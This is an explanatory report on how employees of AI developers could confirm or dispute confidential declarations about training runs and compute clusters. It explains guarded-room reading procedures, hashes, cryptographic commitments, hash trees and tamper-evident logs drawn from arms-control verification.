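# How employees could check an AI developer's declarations without exposing its model weights or code

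## What developers would declare and why employees would check it

Employee verification of AI declarations is a proposed way for a government or an international body to check whether an AI developer has reported its work truthfully. Suppose a rule requires developers to report their large training runs, and one developer reports that it trained a model on four thousand chips for eleven weeks, using data from which it had removed the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. It also reports that the finished model scored below the danger threshold on a test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. But an engineer who worked on the run recalls that the team put the sequence data back in the eighth week, and that the test score came from a copy of the model saved before then.

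The engineer may have misremembered, or the developer may have repeated the test later without telling her. But she knows things about the run that an outside inspector would struggle to find out, so comparing her memory with the report would be useful. This is awkward to arrange because the report contains secrets that the developer will not show to outsiders, and because she works for the company she would be contradicting. Proposals for handling these problems range from using an ordinary personal computer in a guarded room to using cryptography and specially protected hardware.

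The *developer* here is the party whose report is being checked. It may be a company or, under a treaty, the state that is responsible for the company. The technical literature calls it the Prover, a term from computer security. The *verifier* is the government body or third party that checks whether reports are true and complete. A *declaration* is the developer's confidential report on its chips, training runs, evaluations or deployments (the use of finished models by customers or the developer itself).

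### Where the idea comes from

Most of this work began with treaties. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading their study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, as an answer to how the United States and China could each tell that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. A working paper that RAND, an American research organisation, posted in July 2025 addresses the same problem and gives employees a more definite role in solving it. Its researchers reviewed published work and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware, machine learning and international relations, mainly to catch errors and omissions. The paper had not been peer reviewed when RAND posted it. The researchers analysed their designs on paper by trying to break them, and they warn that many of the technologies still need to be built and stress-tested.

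The methods do not depend on a treaty, though. Scher and Thiergart write that the methods could also help regulate companies domestically, but they leave a proper study of domestic rules, and of adversaries weaker than a state, to future work. An earlier paper, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), recommends that a US government agency regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies, the ones building the most capable models. Officials would ask which capabilities impressed or worried the staff most, how far AI was speeding up research, and what the company's safety plans and culture were like. Such questions give early warning, while checking a declaration is a narrower job because the employee has a particular claim to confirm or dispute.

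Whistleblowing is related to both, but it is older and broader. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) treats it as a tool for uncovering breaches of AI regulations, and the law and the cases matter a good deal to whether any employee would speak. But the engineer in the example need not think of herself as a whistleblower. She only has to know something that doesn't fit what her employer declared, and she may not know that a rule exists or that anyone has broken it.

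It also matters who interviews the employees. In nuclear arms control, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has acted as a third-party verifier, while the United States and the Soviet Union also checked each other directly. A developer may more readily trust a third party not to seek its secrets, but a third party may take longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major state. The RAND researchers suggest a possible compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct the interviews.

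### What a declaration would hold

Under the RAND scheme, organisations that own or use large amounts of AI computing power would declare both what they own and what they do with it. The ownership part covers clusters, meaning groups of connected AI chips under one owner's control. The part about use is far more revealing. It would include:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which allow anyone who holds them to run it;
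- the training data, and the usage data, meaning what users typed in and what the model produced;
- the training code;
- whatever else the checks require, such as intermediate results of computations and figures on how heavily the chips were working.

This is most of what an AI company has to sell. Declarations of ownership are less sensitive, and the RAND researchers point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

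Different parts of a declaration can go to different readers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) would have companies report information about development and deployment only to government, and information about risks and safeguards to government, other developers and independent experts. The RAND scheme would cover much more material under stricter secrecy. The verifier would receive nearly everything, but only through technology that lets it test the material without reading it.

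Declarations are useful even though a dishonest developer can lie in them. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that it is much easier to check a concrete claim about a known thing than to prove that something does not exist. For example, a developer can open up the records of one team's work, but it can hardly demonstrate that no other team exists. Declarations reduce part of the problem to checking concrete claims. If a developer lies, they also put a specific false statement on file that somebody may recognise.

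The scheme covers only large-scale work, which the RAND researchers define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They exclude smaller projects because a verifier who tried to account for every few dozen AI chips would soon have to account for ordinary consumers' hardware too. A hundred high-end gaming graphics cards have about the same computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The scheme can therefore cover a rule about 90 per cent of a model's training data but may not cover a rule about all of it, because a violation in the last few per cent may use little computing power. The engineer's complaint could easily fall outside the scheme for this reason. A set of pathogen sequences may be a tiny share of the data in a large run, so a method that re-runs random segments could miss it, whereas someone who watched the team put it back would remember.

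### Four things to verify

The RAND researchers started from the IAEA's practice of asking whether a declaration is correct and complete, and arrived at four things a verifier must establish. First, the declared uses of computing power are accurate, meaning the developer really did the training or deployment it describes. Second, those uses comply with the rule. Third, the declared clusters have no large hidden uses. Fourth, there are no large hidden clusters.

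A declaration can be accurate even if the run it describes breaks a rule. In the example, the declaration is inaccurate if the engineer is right. If the developer had reported the sequence data, the declaration would have been accurate, but the run would still have broken a rule against using such data. An employee can check a declaration's accuracy from memory without knowing what the rule requires.

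If all four hold, the developer has not used computing power on a large scale to break the rule. Small violations of different kinds could still add up, so the researchers suggest setting a lower threshold for each check than for the whole. A developer that wants to cheat will do it in whichever way the four checks are least likely to catch, so the whole arrangement is roughly as strong as its weakest check. For example, even an excellent way of confirming declared training runs would not detect an undeclared data centre.

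### Where employees fit among the methods

The RAND paper groups the possible methods into six layers: security features inside the AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power draw, whistleblower programmes, interviews with personnel, and national intelligence work. Each layer could in principle cover all four checks by itself. Employees are involved mainly in the whistleblower programmes and the interviews. A whistleblower intends to reveal a violation, while an interviewee may reveal one by accident, for instance by contradicting a colleague. Intelligence agencies may also recruit employees as sources, but unlike the employee-checking schemes, they do not need the developer's cooperation.

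One reason to use people is that the technical methods are weak. The RAND researchers expect the security features in current AI chips to be breakable, and they list unsolved technical problems for the taps and sensors too. Interviews and whistleblower programmes are cheap, have long precedents and could start at short notice. They also protect the technical methods, because a developer would need people to tamper with a sensor, and those people could report it.

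Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims, from how a company develops its models to how many chips a factory makes. The RAND researchers call the effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The RAND view seems better for declarations in particular, because a state or company with a strong motive can confine a violation to a small group of trusted people. That group may shrink further as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

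Using employees to check declarations has also been studied less than the general enthusiasm for involving employees suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include whistleblower protections and four of which include human intelligence and interviews. But it lists both as ways to find hidden computing capacity. For auditing declared training runs, it lists only cryptographic proof of training and re-running declared work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes somewhat closer. It describes inspections of AI developers that combine interviews, audits of documents and training records, and possibly code reviews. It also proposes regular in-person conversations with staff, because a determined developer could otherwise stop them from contacting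 the verifier at all.

### Which employees could notice which falsehood

Employees can dispute a declaration only if it touches on something they know. The RAND researchers applied this to each type of violation as follows.

| What the developer is hiding | Staff who would have information about it |
|---|---|
| A declared training run or deployment differs from what really happened, or breaks the rule | Researchers and engineers who worked on it; executives, managers and officials who discussed or ordered the violation; specialists who set out to fool the technical checks |
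| A declared cluster has a large undeclared use | All of these kinds of staff, including engineers on a legitimate project that the developer altered as cover; also the staff who manage or oversee the cluster |
| A large cluster exists that nobody declared | Researchers, engineers, decision-makers and specialists as before; also builders, maintenance and security staff, the people who designed and set up the cluster, suppliers of chips, energy and equipment, and staff in finance, procurement and legal departments |

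This is informed judgement about who would know what, and it doesn't estimate how many of them would report it. Electricians, guards and accountants would see signs of a hidden data centre, and many of them have no stake in keeping it secret. Far fewer people would see signs that a statement about a training run was false. The executives who ordered the falsehood and the specialists who disguised it have strong reasons to keep quiet, so the verifier depends largely on the researchers and engineers who did the declared work. Big AI projects usually have hundreds of contributors, but only some of them would know that the sequence data went back in during week eight.

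A false evaluation result may be even harder to catch. The engineers who trained the model may never have seen the test, and the people who ran the test may not know which saved copy of the model they were given. Each group could find its own part of the declaration correct even though the whole is false. Someone has to check how the parts fit together, for example by asking whether the copy that was tested is the one the declaration describes.

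### Two ways to use what an employee knows

The verifier can ask the employee to read the relevant part of the declaration and report whether it is right, or to state facts that should appear in the declaration, which are then compared with it. The RAND paper mentions both methods and favors using technology that protects confidentiality for either one.

Employees who read a declaration can recognise errors they would never think to mention. An engineer asked to describe the run might talk about hardware failures for an hour, but she would stop at a false statement that the data contained no pathogen sequences. The drawback is that reading the declaration may reveal details she didn't know. It also shows her which answer would please her employer, and an honest person with a hazy memory may defer to the printed version. The low-tech way to arrange a reading is the *overseen computer*, an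 ordinary personal computer that holds part of a declaration while both sides guard the room and neither sees the screen.

With stated facts, the employee answers before seeing the developer's answer. The engineer might enter the number of chips, the week the run ended, and whether the data ever included pathogen sequences. Colleagues who want to protect the company need to know the official story in some detail if they have to give the same facts separately. But this only works if somebody has chosen the right questions beforehand and the answers can be compared fairly. "About four thousand chips" should not count as a contradiction of 4,096. An engineer who handled the first phase of training may also understand "the training data" differently from a colleague who handled the last, and a mismatch between their answers would prove nothing about honesty.

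### Three secrets to protect

The developer's property has to stay hidden from the verifier. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security in all verification, because a party must reveal enough to show that it complies, and anything else it reveals may help a rival. They write mainly about states, but expect that methods good enough to reassure an army or an intelligence service could usually protect commercial secrets too. One defence is to limit how much information gets out. A single yes or no tells the verifier very little, and copying a large model's weights may take terabytes, but even a few kilobytes might be enough to reveal an algorithm.

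The employee's answer has to stay hidden from the developer, which could otherwise punish her for it or threaten to. The length of her visit could also reveal her answer. If an employee who objects stays in the room for an hour and everyone else leaves after ten minutes, the developer learns who objected, so the RAND researchers suggest visits of equal length for all. They also suggest that both sides agree on what the verifier may ask. Employees could then tell the developer if the verifier pressed them for trade secrets, without revealing how they answered the permitted questions.

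The last risk is that an employee checking the declaration learns secrets about other projects. Companies and governments protect such secrets through *compartmentalization*, dividing work so that each person knows only a small part of it. An engineer who checks one training run should therefore see only the parts of the declaration that concern her own work. But compartmentalization is also the obvious way to hide a violation. A narrower extract exposes less but gives the engineer less to contradict, and a developer that chooses the extract could keep her from seeing the false statement at all.

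If the engineer can read the declaration but the verifier cannot, the developer could also file a false version and show the engineer a true one. The verifier can detect this with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file changes. By comparing the hash of the filed declaration with the hash of the version on the engineer's screen, the verifier can tell whether the two match without reading either.

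Comparing an employee's statements with a developer's declaration requires a machine that both sides can trust to keep their information secret. A *secure enclave* is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The declaration and the employee's statements could go in encrypted, and only the result of the comparison would come out. *Attestation* is a report, digitally signed by the hardware, of which software an enclave is running. It lets the developer and the verifier confirm that the enclave is running the program they both approved, provided that the hardware is sound.

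## The overseen personal computer, step by step

An overseen computer needs none of this special hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the RAND working paper discussed above, describes the computer in a footnote to its appendix on whistleblower programmes and calls it a "low-tech" option. The appendix itself covers the visits and the rules of conversation that would accompany the reading.

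The RAND researchers explain why each side could feel protected, but they don't report a trial of the procedure, and no other research paper seems to report one either. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways of checking limits on AI research, including interviews and signed statements by staff, but doesn't mention an overseen computer. A company or a government may have tried something similar without publishing it, but there seem to be no figures on how long a session takes or how often an employee would spot a false entry. This is a bit surprising because a trial would take few resources. A company could put a false line into a copy of an old project list, ask twenty engineers to read it under the procedure's conditions, and count how many notice.

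Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. But they were rating these methods in general, and the guarded room has additional requirements.

### Inside the room

The developer first loads files onto the computer. Baker and colleagues mention training code and information on how the developer divided its computing power among projects. An ordinary computer can display both, and an engineer could recognise things in each. For instance, if she wrote the part of the code that removes pathogen sequences from the training data, she can check whether the declared version skips that step. The developer chooses what to load, and the computer doesn't need a network connection, so the developer knows which of its secrets are on it. The verifier has no assurance yet, because the developer could have loaded anything.

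A representative of the developer then guards the computer. People may use it for only two purposes: employees with permission read claims related to their own work, and the verifier obtains a hash. The guard assures the developer that nobody copies the files, photographs the screen or opens a folder unrelated to their work.

The employee reads only the part of the declaration that concerns her, which keeps the developer's other projects secret. But the verifier needs to know what this extract should contain, because a missing item makes the declaration false only if the developer has presented the list as complete. For example, leaving out a project would falsify a list headed "all projects on the eastern cluster from January to June", but not one headed "some projects on the eastern cluster". The RAND appendix does not discuss such headings, but the check for omissions seems to depend on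 them.

While the employee reads, one representative each from the developer and the verifier stay in the room, but neither can see her monitor or keyboard. According to Baker and colleagues, a suitable room layout and joint physical security would assure the verifier that the employee is reviewing the material, and assure the developer that the verifier isn't reading it. The verifier could also be sure that the developer isn't looking at the employee's screen, which makes it harder to intimidate her. The keyboard is hidden because a search term she typed, such as "pathogen", would reveal what worries her.

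The footnote doesn't specify the layout. The simplest one would probably seat the employee with her back to a bare wall, facing the two representatives, who would see only the back of the monitor. Both sides would want to search the room for cameras first, because a verifier's camera behind her could capture trade secrets and a developer's camera could record which line she lingered on. The representatives would still see her face. If she frowns and scrolls back and forth, the developer's representative may guess that she has found a problem. A partition would hide her expression but make it harder for the verifier to confirm that she was reading at all.

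The verifier takes away only a hash, which it uses to check that the computer held the same file that the developer declared. A common kind of hash is 64 characters long, so the engineer could copy it onto paper instead of using a memory stick. Representatives of both sides could inspect the paper, and the developer would know that nothing else had left the room. If the engineer reads only an extract, the developer must have filed a hash for that extract, because a hash of the whole declaration would not match it. A short list also needs a secret random number mixed in before hashing, which turns the hash into a commitment. Otherwise the verifier might guess the contents of the list and test each guess against the hash.

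At this point the verifier doesn't know what the employee thought of the declaration. Baker and colleagues have the reading take place during an interview, in which the verifier asks her to check the relevant claims. They don't explain how she would answer with the developer's representative a few metres away. Presumably she would go into a second room alone with the verifier, as would every other visitor, whether or not they had anything to report.

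### Getting employees to the room

The visits take place in person because the RAND design has to work even if the developer, or a state behind it, might block or alter an employee's messages and punish her for them. Encrypted connections and anonymous browsing tools such as Tor protect a message in transit, but they don't help much if a camera points at the employee's desk or someone has tampered with her laptop. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the verifier secure a building, perhaps an office near the developer's. The rules could then require the developer to send relevant employees there at regular intervals.

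Regular visits by the whole team provide cover, because an engineer who made her own appointment with an inspector would reveal that she might have something to report. Giving every visitor the same amount of time keeps the length of a visit from revealing who reported a problem, but it also means that each visit must be long enough for the person with the most to say. If checking a list takes ten minutes and describing a discrepancy takes forty, everyone has to stay for at least fifty, and most people will have nothing to do for much of that time.

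Seeing every relevant employee of a large company could take a long time. Baker and colleagues counted 529 people whom Meta publicly listed as contributors to its Llama 3 models. One room that handled eight visitors a day would need 67 working days, or about three months, to see them all. Several rooms would shorten this, but some suppliers are far bigger. The chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business AWS each have around 100,000 employees. The RAND researchers suggest sending mainly the most relevant staff from such companies, and they accept that the verifier would miss some people who know something. They think anonymous internet tools may still be good enough for employees whom nobody watches closely.

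The developer might also lie about who the relevant employees are. The verifier could compare the names with publications and social media profiles, or ask visitors questions that a person in their role should be able to answer. It could also check whether the team is roughly the usual size for its work. If the developer sends impostors or leaves people out, it creates another secret that the visitors could report.

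Employees can speak more freely if the verifier secures the building, but Baker and colleagues want both sides to secure the place where the employee reads. A developer might reasonably hesitate to bring its training code into a building that the verifier controls. The two sides could perhaps guard the computer room jointly and leave the interview rooms to the verifier.

### What people may ask and say

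Both sides would agree beforehand on what an employee may disclose. The RAND proposal would protect high-level descriptions of a possible violation and information that helps the verifier investigate it. It would not protect digital transfers of models, data or code, except through technology that keeps them confidential. An engineer could report that a run on about 4,000 chips is missing from the list, but she could not hand over a memory stick with the run's code.

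The agreement would also limit what the verifier may tell her and what it may ask. The developer can't sit in on the interview to enforce this, so it relies on its staff to report improper questions. If the verifier pressed hundreds of visitors for secrets, the developer would probably soon find out and object.

This works best if every visitor hears the same questions. If the verifier asks "which project is missing?" only after a visitor has reported a gap, an engineer who truthfully tells her employer which questions she heard would reveal her answer. A fixed list avoids this, but makes it harder for the verifier to follow up on an interesting remark while the engineer is still there. Ending every interview with the same open question, such as whether there is anything else worth looking into, could help.

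Scher suggests a different safeguard for interviews, which is that the researcher's country of origin might oversee them to guard against misconduct. That could protect her from a bullying foreign inspector, but if her own government is under suspicion, its official would hear her accuse it. Scher and Thiergart would instead hold interviews on neutral ground, with guarantees of safety. For checking declarations, it seems better to let the employee talk to the verifier alone and report any misconduct afterwards, because she may want to contradict her own side.

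### An engineer finds a run missing

Suppose an engineer works on a team that trains models on a cluster of 12,000 chips. In July she visits the verifier's office, where the overseen computer shows her a list headed "all projects on this cluster, January to June". The list covers 26 weeks and has four entries. A chip-week is one chip working for one week.

| Project | Average number of chips | Chip-weeks over 26 weeks |
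|---|---|---|
| Main language model | 6,000 | 156,000 |
| Image model | 3,000 | 78,000 |
| Coding model | 2,000 | 52,000 |
| Small experiments | 1,000 | 26,000 |
| Total | 12,000 | 312,000 |

She remembers a fifth project because network faults during it twice got her out of bed. In March and April, a colleague ran a job on about 4,000 chips for nine weeks. That is about 36,000 chip-weeks, and nothing on the list looks like it.

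Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more of it a developer accounts for, the less is left for hidden work. The four projects account for all 12,000 chips, so if the engineer is right about the run and the cluster, the run's chip-weeks must be included in those four entries. The entry for small experiments is too small to contain them all, so the developer has either counted the run as part of something else or overstated another project to hide it.

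The explanation may be innocent. The run could be the main phase of the coding model, under an official name she never heard. That would leave 16,000 chip-weeks for the coding model's other 17 weeks, or a little under 1,000 chips on average, which is possible. The colleague may also have used rented chips in another data centre, in which case the run belongs on a different list. Or she may have the months wrong.

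She doesn't have to decide between these. In the interview room, she tells the verifier the run's approximate size and dates and the name her team used for it, all of which the agreed bounds allow. Then she waits until her time is up, like everyone else.

The same check would probably miss a small project. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Work on that scale would fall under the list's line for small experiments, where readers could not tell that it had been left out.

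### From her report to an inquiry

The verifier now has a claim that might or might not point to a violation. Baker and colleagues describe increasingly forceful responses to such ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification. Here, the verifier might ask the developer to list every job on the cluster that used more than 1,000 chips and to state which of the four projects each belonged to. If the developer replies that the missing run was part of the coding model, the engineer and several colleagues could read the fuller list on their next visit. The verifier still has the hash of the original list, so the developer can't replace that list undetected and claim that the run was there all along.

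A badly timed question from the verifier seems at least as likely to expose an employee as a glimpse of her screen. If the verifier asks about a nine-week run in March on the day after her visit, the developer will look up who visited. It would be safer to wait until the whole team has visited and then ask the same question about every cluster, although this slows the inquiry. Even that may not protect her if only three people knew about the run. The RAND appendix calls for strong internal processes to protect confidentiality but doesn't work through this case.

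If the developer's answer doesn't settle the matter, the verifier could investigate the team, cluster or period in question. It might interview more people and re-check a larger sample of the declared work. The IAEA does something comparable when it re-establishes a nuclear facility's inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see the expense as an advantage because it gives a developer a reason to fill in its declarations carefully.

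Written records would help at this stage. Scher's catalogue of mechanisms includes a duty to keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs, and to submit selected ones when inspectors ask. He also observes that researchers often create a paper trail anyway, because they benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments. Nine weeks of work on 4,000 chips would normally leave traces in all of these records. Inspectors know from the engineer's report which weeks to ask about.

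The next step would be to let more people read the declaration directly. Baker and colleagues would start with the employees who know the work best, who may already have had this access through the visits. They would go as far as letting the verifier inspect the code itself, but this would end the confidentiality that the overseen computer was meant to protect. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the developer turn off some or all of its clusters during the investigation, to be sure that no violation was continuing on them. The economic cost would be high. The enforcing parties could also impose partial penalties, so that a developer would gain less from committing several violations that each look ambiguous.

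Employees can make things up too, especially if the verifier pays for successful reports. The RAND researchers suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. The engineer's memory is similarly a good reason to open an inquiry but a poor basis for a penalty, because she may have been wrong about which cluster her colleague used.

### Trusting the machine

Baker and colleagues don't specify who supplies the computer. If the developer does, the verifier has to trust that the machine displays the right file and doesn't record what the engineer opens or types. A machine supplied by the verifier could secretly store or transmit the code, so the developer would have to trust that it doesn't. The RAND researchers, discussing other verification equipment, point out that the verifier can avoid deliberate flaws by buying from suppliers it trusts. This would reassure the verifier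 but not the developer.

The software raises the same difficulty. Linux, a widely used operating system, contains millions of lines of code, and people have found over 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it in recent years, according to figures that Baker and colleagues cite. They expect that software with a narrow purpose could be much shorter. That seems especially true of software that only has to display text and calculate a hash, so the two sides might be able to inspect all of it.

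They could also buy several identical computers from an ordinary shop, pick one at random for the session and take the others apart. Whoever kept the chosen computer afterwards could search it for traces of the code or of the engineer's reading, so the two sides might want to destroy it together. These precautions make cheating harder, but the two sides would still need some trust. Arms control researchers have built very simple hardware for a similar reason.

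The screen must also show the same file that the computer hashes. A matching hash shows that the right file is on the machine, but not that the engineer was looking at it. She couldn't tell a plausible substitute from the list the developer filed. The verifier would normally check by looking at the screen, but the procedure forbids this. One solution would be to use a single short program that displays the file and calculates its hash, and have experts from both sides read the program beforehand. They would then need to be sure that the computer was running that program, so they would again have to ask who supplied the computer.

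### What a reader can take in and take away

Baker and colleagues point out that human auditors remember the confidential information they read, whereas an operator can wipe an AI system's memory of it. This is less of a problem when an employee reads about her own project, since she already knew most of the material and could have leaked it without any visit. The problem gets worse as the extract grows to include neighbouring projects.

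An engineer could also leak secrets in her private conversation with the verifier. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure, and an engineer might be able to explain one in a few sentences. The agreed bounds forbid this, but nobody from the developer is in the room to stop her. The developer has to rely on her discretion, as it already does when she talks to friends at other companies.

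An AI system could do some of the reading in place of employees. Scher describes an arrangement in which an AI system screens all the code at a company and reports only what bears on the rules. It could get through far more code than any employee, who might manage a few familiar files and a handful of settings in an hour. He warns that outside inspectors would struggle to confirm that the right review takes place every time, and that the AI system would have to be competent and resistant to manipulation. The system would also lack employees' knowledge of past work at the company. If the developer submitted tidy code it had never used, the AI system might find nothing wrong, while an engineer who had spent two months on the real code could notice quickly.

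Neither of them could judge a model's weights by reading them. The numbers would mean nothing to them, and looking at one per second would take more than 31,000 years for a model with a trillion parameters. Stored at two bytes each, those parameters take up two terabytes. This fits on a single drive, and Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 price of $90 for one of that size. But to run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. An ordinary personal computer might have 32 gigabytes of it, about one sixtieth of what this model needs.

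The computer could still calculate a hash of the weights to check whether they are the ones the developer declared, but it couldn't show whether the model can help someone build a weapon. An engineer in the guarded room can read a declared test score and object if she remembers a different one. But repeating the test requires a secure enclave or a jointly guarded cluster, such as the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose.

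### Loyal employees

This works only if someone is willing to contradict the developer. Baker and colleagues list measures that might encourage people to speak, including training, financial rewards and asylum. They are unsure whether these would overcome a developer's determined effort to compartmentalize the work and keep its staff loyal.

The private reading should still work better than signed statements from employees. Scher considers periodic statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each asserting that the company is doing no prohibited research. He expects these to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. An employer can see who refused to sign, but it shouldn't be able to see what an engineer told the verifier. The engineer also responds to a specific list instead of vouching for the whole company. The overseen computer therefore helps employees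 who want to speak but fear the consequences, though it does little about those who would rather protect the company.

Some insiders may be less loyal than a developer hopes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, argues that people involved in a secret violation may themselves worry about the danger from superintelligent AI. This is plausible for some researchers, but a developer picking staff for a secret run would presumably try to avoid them. So if the whole team reads the list and nobody objects, the list may be accurate, or the people who could have corrected it may have decided not to.

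## Cryptographic ways to fix a declaration and compare statements with it

The guarded room works only while people watch the door, the screen and each other. Cryptography can replace some of this watching with mathematics. A developer can seal a whole declaration on the day it files it, then reveal one line to one employee months later. It can also help compare that line with what she remembers without learning what she remembers. Most of the support for these methods comes from mathematical proofs, which hold only if their assumptions do, typically that some calculation would take any computer too long and that people keep certain numbers secret.

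### Sealing a statement

The hash that the verifier copies in the guarded room fixes a file, but it doesn't always hide the file's contents. Scher mentions a possible rule limiting computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data. Suppose a developer has to declare this share as a whole percentage and hands over a bare hash of its answer. There are only 101 possible answers, from 0 to 100, so anyone with the hash can use a laptop to compute all 101 hashes in an instant and see which one matches.

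To prevent this, the developer picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the message *m*, and hands over

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is the hash function and *c* is the commitment. The developer opens the commitment later by revealing *r* and *m*, and anyone can then recompute *c* as a check. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, describe two properties that a commitment needs. *Hiding* means that nobody can work out *m* from *c*. *Binding* means that the developer can't change *m* afterwards and still match *c*.

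The random number *r* keeps the declared value hidden. If *r* is 128 bits long, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and someone who wants to test the guess "5 per cent" has to try them one by one. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker using a Bitcoin-mining chip, which computes about 200 trillion hashes a second. Such a chip would need more than 50 million billion years to try every value of *r*. A hash made without a random number is much weaker. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in a month the same chip could recover any hashed passage of meaningful text shorter than about seven tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

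The developer needs a fresh random number for every statement, because otherwise someone who saw one statement opened could guess the others. It also has to keep these numbers. Since it could claim to have lost an inconvenient one, the rules should probably treat a commitment it can't open like a false declaration.

To break the binding, the developer would have to find two different messages with the same hash. By trial and error, this takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for a hash of n bits, or 2¹²⁸ for the common length of 256 bits. Somebody could find a shortcut, as happened with SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers produced two different PDF documents with the same hash. Rival governments may distrust each other's choice of function. Philippe and colleagues point out that each side can propose one, and that known methods combine the two so that the commitment stays secure if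 at least one of them is sound.

### Opening one line of a declaration

If the developer seals a whole declaration with a single commitment, it can't open just the lines that concern one engineer. A *hash tree* lets the developer open only those lines.

For a declaration with 1,024 lines, the developer commits to each line separately, which gives 1,024 hashes. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512. Each further round halves the number again, and after ten rounds in total, one hash, called the root, remains. The verifier receives only the root, which would change if any line changed.

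Months later, the engineer wants to check line 700. The developer gives her the line, its random number and ten hashes, one for the neighbouring line and one for the neighbour at each higher level of the tree. A program hashes her line with its random number, joins the result to the neighbouring line's hash, hashes the pair, and repeats this step with each remaining hash. If the final hash matches the root that the verifier holds, line 700 was in the declaration from the start in exactly these words. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes and reveal nothing about what the other 1,023 lines contain. A declaration with a million lines would need only 20 hashes.

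### The escrow for nuclear declarations

Philippe and colleagues developed this idea for a possible agreement on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States had proposed that North Korea declare its nuclear sites and materials in detail at the outset. North Korea might have feared that the list would be used to choose military targets if the talks collapsed. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) had earlier looked at the same problem for warhead inventories, which most states were reluctant to declare.

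The 2019 scheme lays a grid over North Korea, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart. Each of the 151,200 points has its own place at the bottom of a hash tree, and an 18-digit binary number derived from its coordinates gives the path there from the root. North Korea would have something to declare at only about 100 to 200 points. The entries for the others hold a commitment to the statement that nothing is there, so the root doesn't reveal how many sites exist. North Korean diplomats could bring the root to the talks on a piece of paper, and their government could then open one site's entry at a time as negotiations advanced. An entry can also have layers, so that opening it reveals the type of facility but leaves the number of warheads sealed until inspectors are about to visit.

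Because every point has an entry, North Korea could also respond to accusations without opening other entries. The United States would name the coordinates of a suspected undeclared site, and North Korea would prove whether the site was in the escrow. If it was, both sides would wait for the planned inspection; otherwise, a special inspection would follow. Philippe and colleagues expect the risk of a special inspection to encourage a complete declaration from the start.

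An AI declaration could use clusters and weeks in place of latitude and longitude. A developer that reports on 39 clusters over 26 weeks needs 1,014 entries, which fit into a tree with room for 1,024. Each entry would list the jobs that ran on one cluster in one week. The engineer who remembers a missing run on 4,000 chips could open the nine entries for her cluster in March and April, and the developer could no longer add the run to them. If she does this on the overseen computer, the developer won't find out which weeks interested her. But unlike a map of North Korea, which covers the whole country, a list of clusters includes only the ones that the developer admits to having.

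Philippe and colleagues include a random number from an outside party in the commitment, which shows that the declaring state prepared the commitment after receiving the number. They also suggest that the state repeat its commitment at regular intervals, sign each one, and include a hash of the previous one. A developer that did this weekly would have to settle on its false entry in March, before it knew what the engineer would remember in July. Scher suggests a similar signed ledger of developers' code for later audits. The escrow is a design, which its inventors illustrate with a hypothetical storage site.

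### One record for everyone

The developer could still file a false declaration and show the engineer a true one by giving her the root of a second tree. The simplest remedy is for her to get the root from the verifier, who could post it in the waiting room.

With weekly commitments from dozens of clusters, a shared log would be more practical. People can add entries to this kind of log but can't remove any without being noticed, usually because a hash tree covers the whole list. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a log isn't enough by itself. Its operator can show different versions to different readers, known as a split view, or show an old version that lacks the latest entries. Readers can detect this by comparing what they see, or independent witnesses can do so for them. Witnesses seem better for employees,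 who might be exposed if they compared notes.

Shiina and colleagues built a system for a related problem, which is how users of an AI service can find out what happens to their data. The service's software must record each disclosure of a user's data in a log before the data leaves. The log signs its answers with a secret key, and the matching public key identifies the log. Users check that the service writes to the log that this key identifies, and later accept records only from that log. The log also numbers each user's entries and signs the latest number, so a user who sees that the latest number is 57 but has no entry 31 knows that an entry is missing.

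In a test, an AI agent performed 723 tasks on simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Logging added 0.44 per cent to the average time per task, and all 13,402 requests that left the system matched entries in the log. A verifier could use the same technique by printing the log's public key on each employee's invitation. But the log runs inside secure enclaves, so its guarantees depend on that hardware. Shiina and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests are not a formal security proof.

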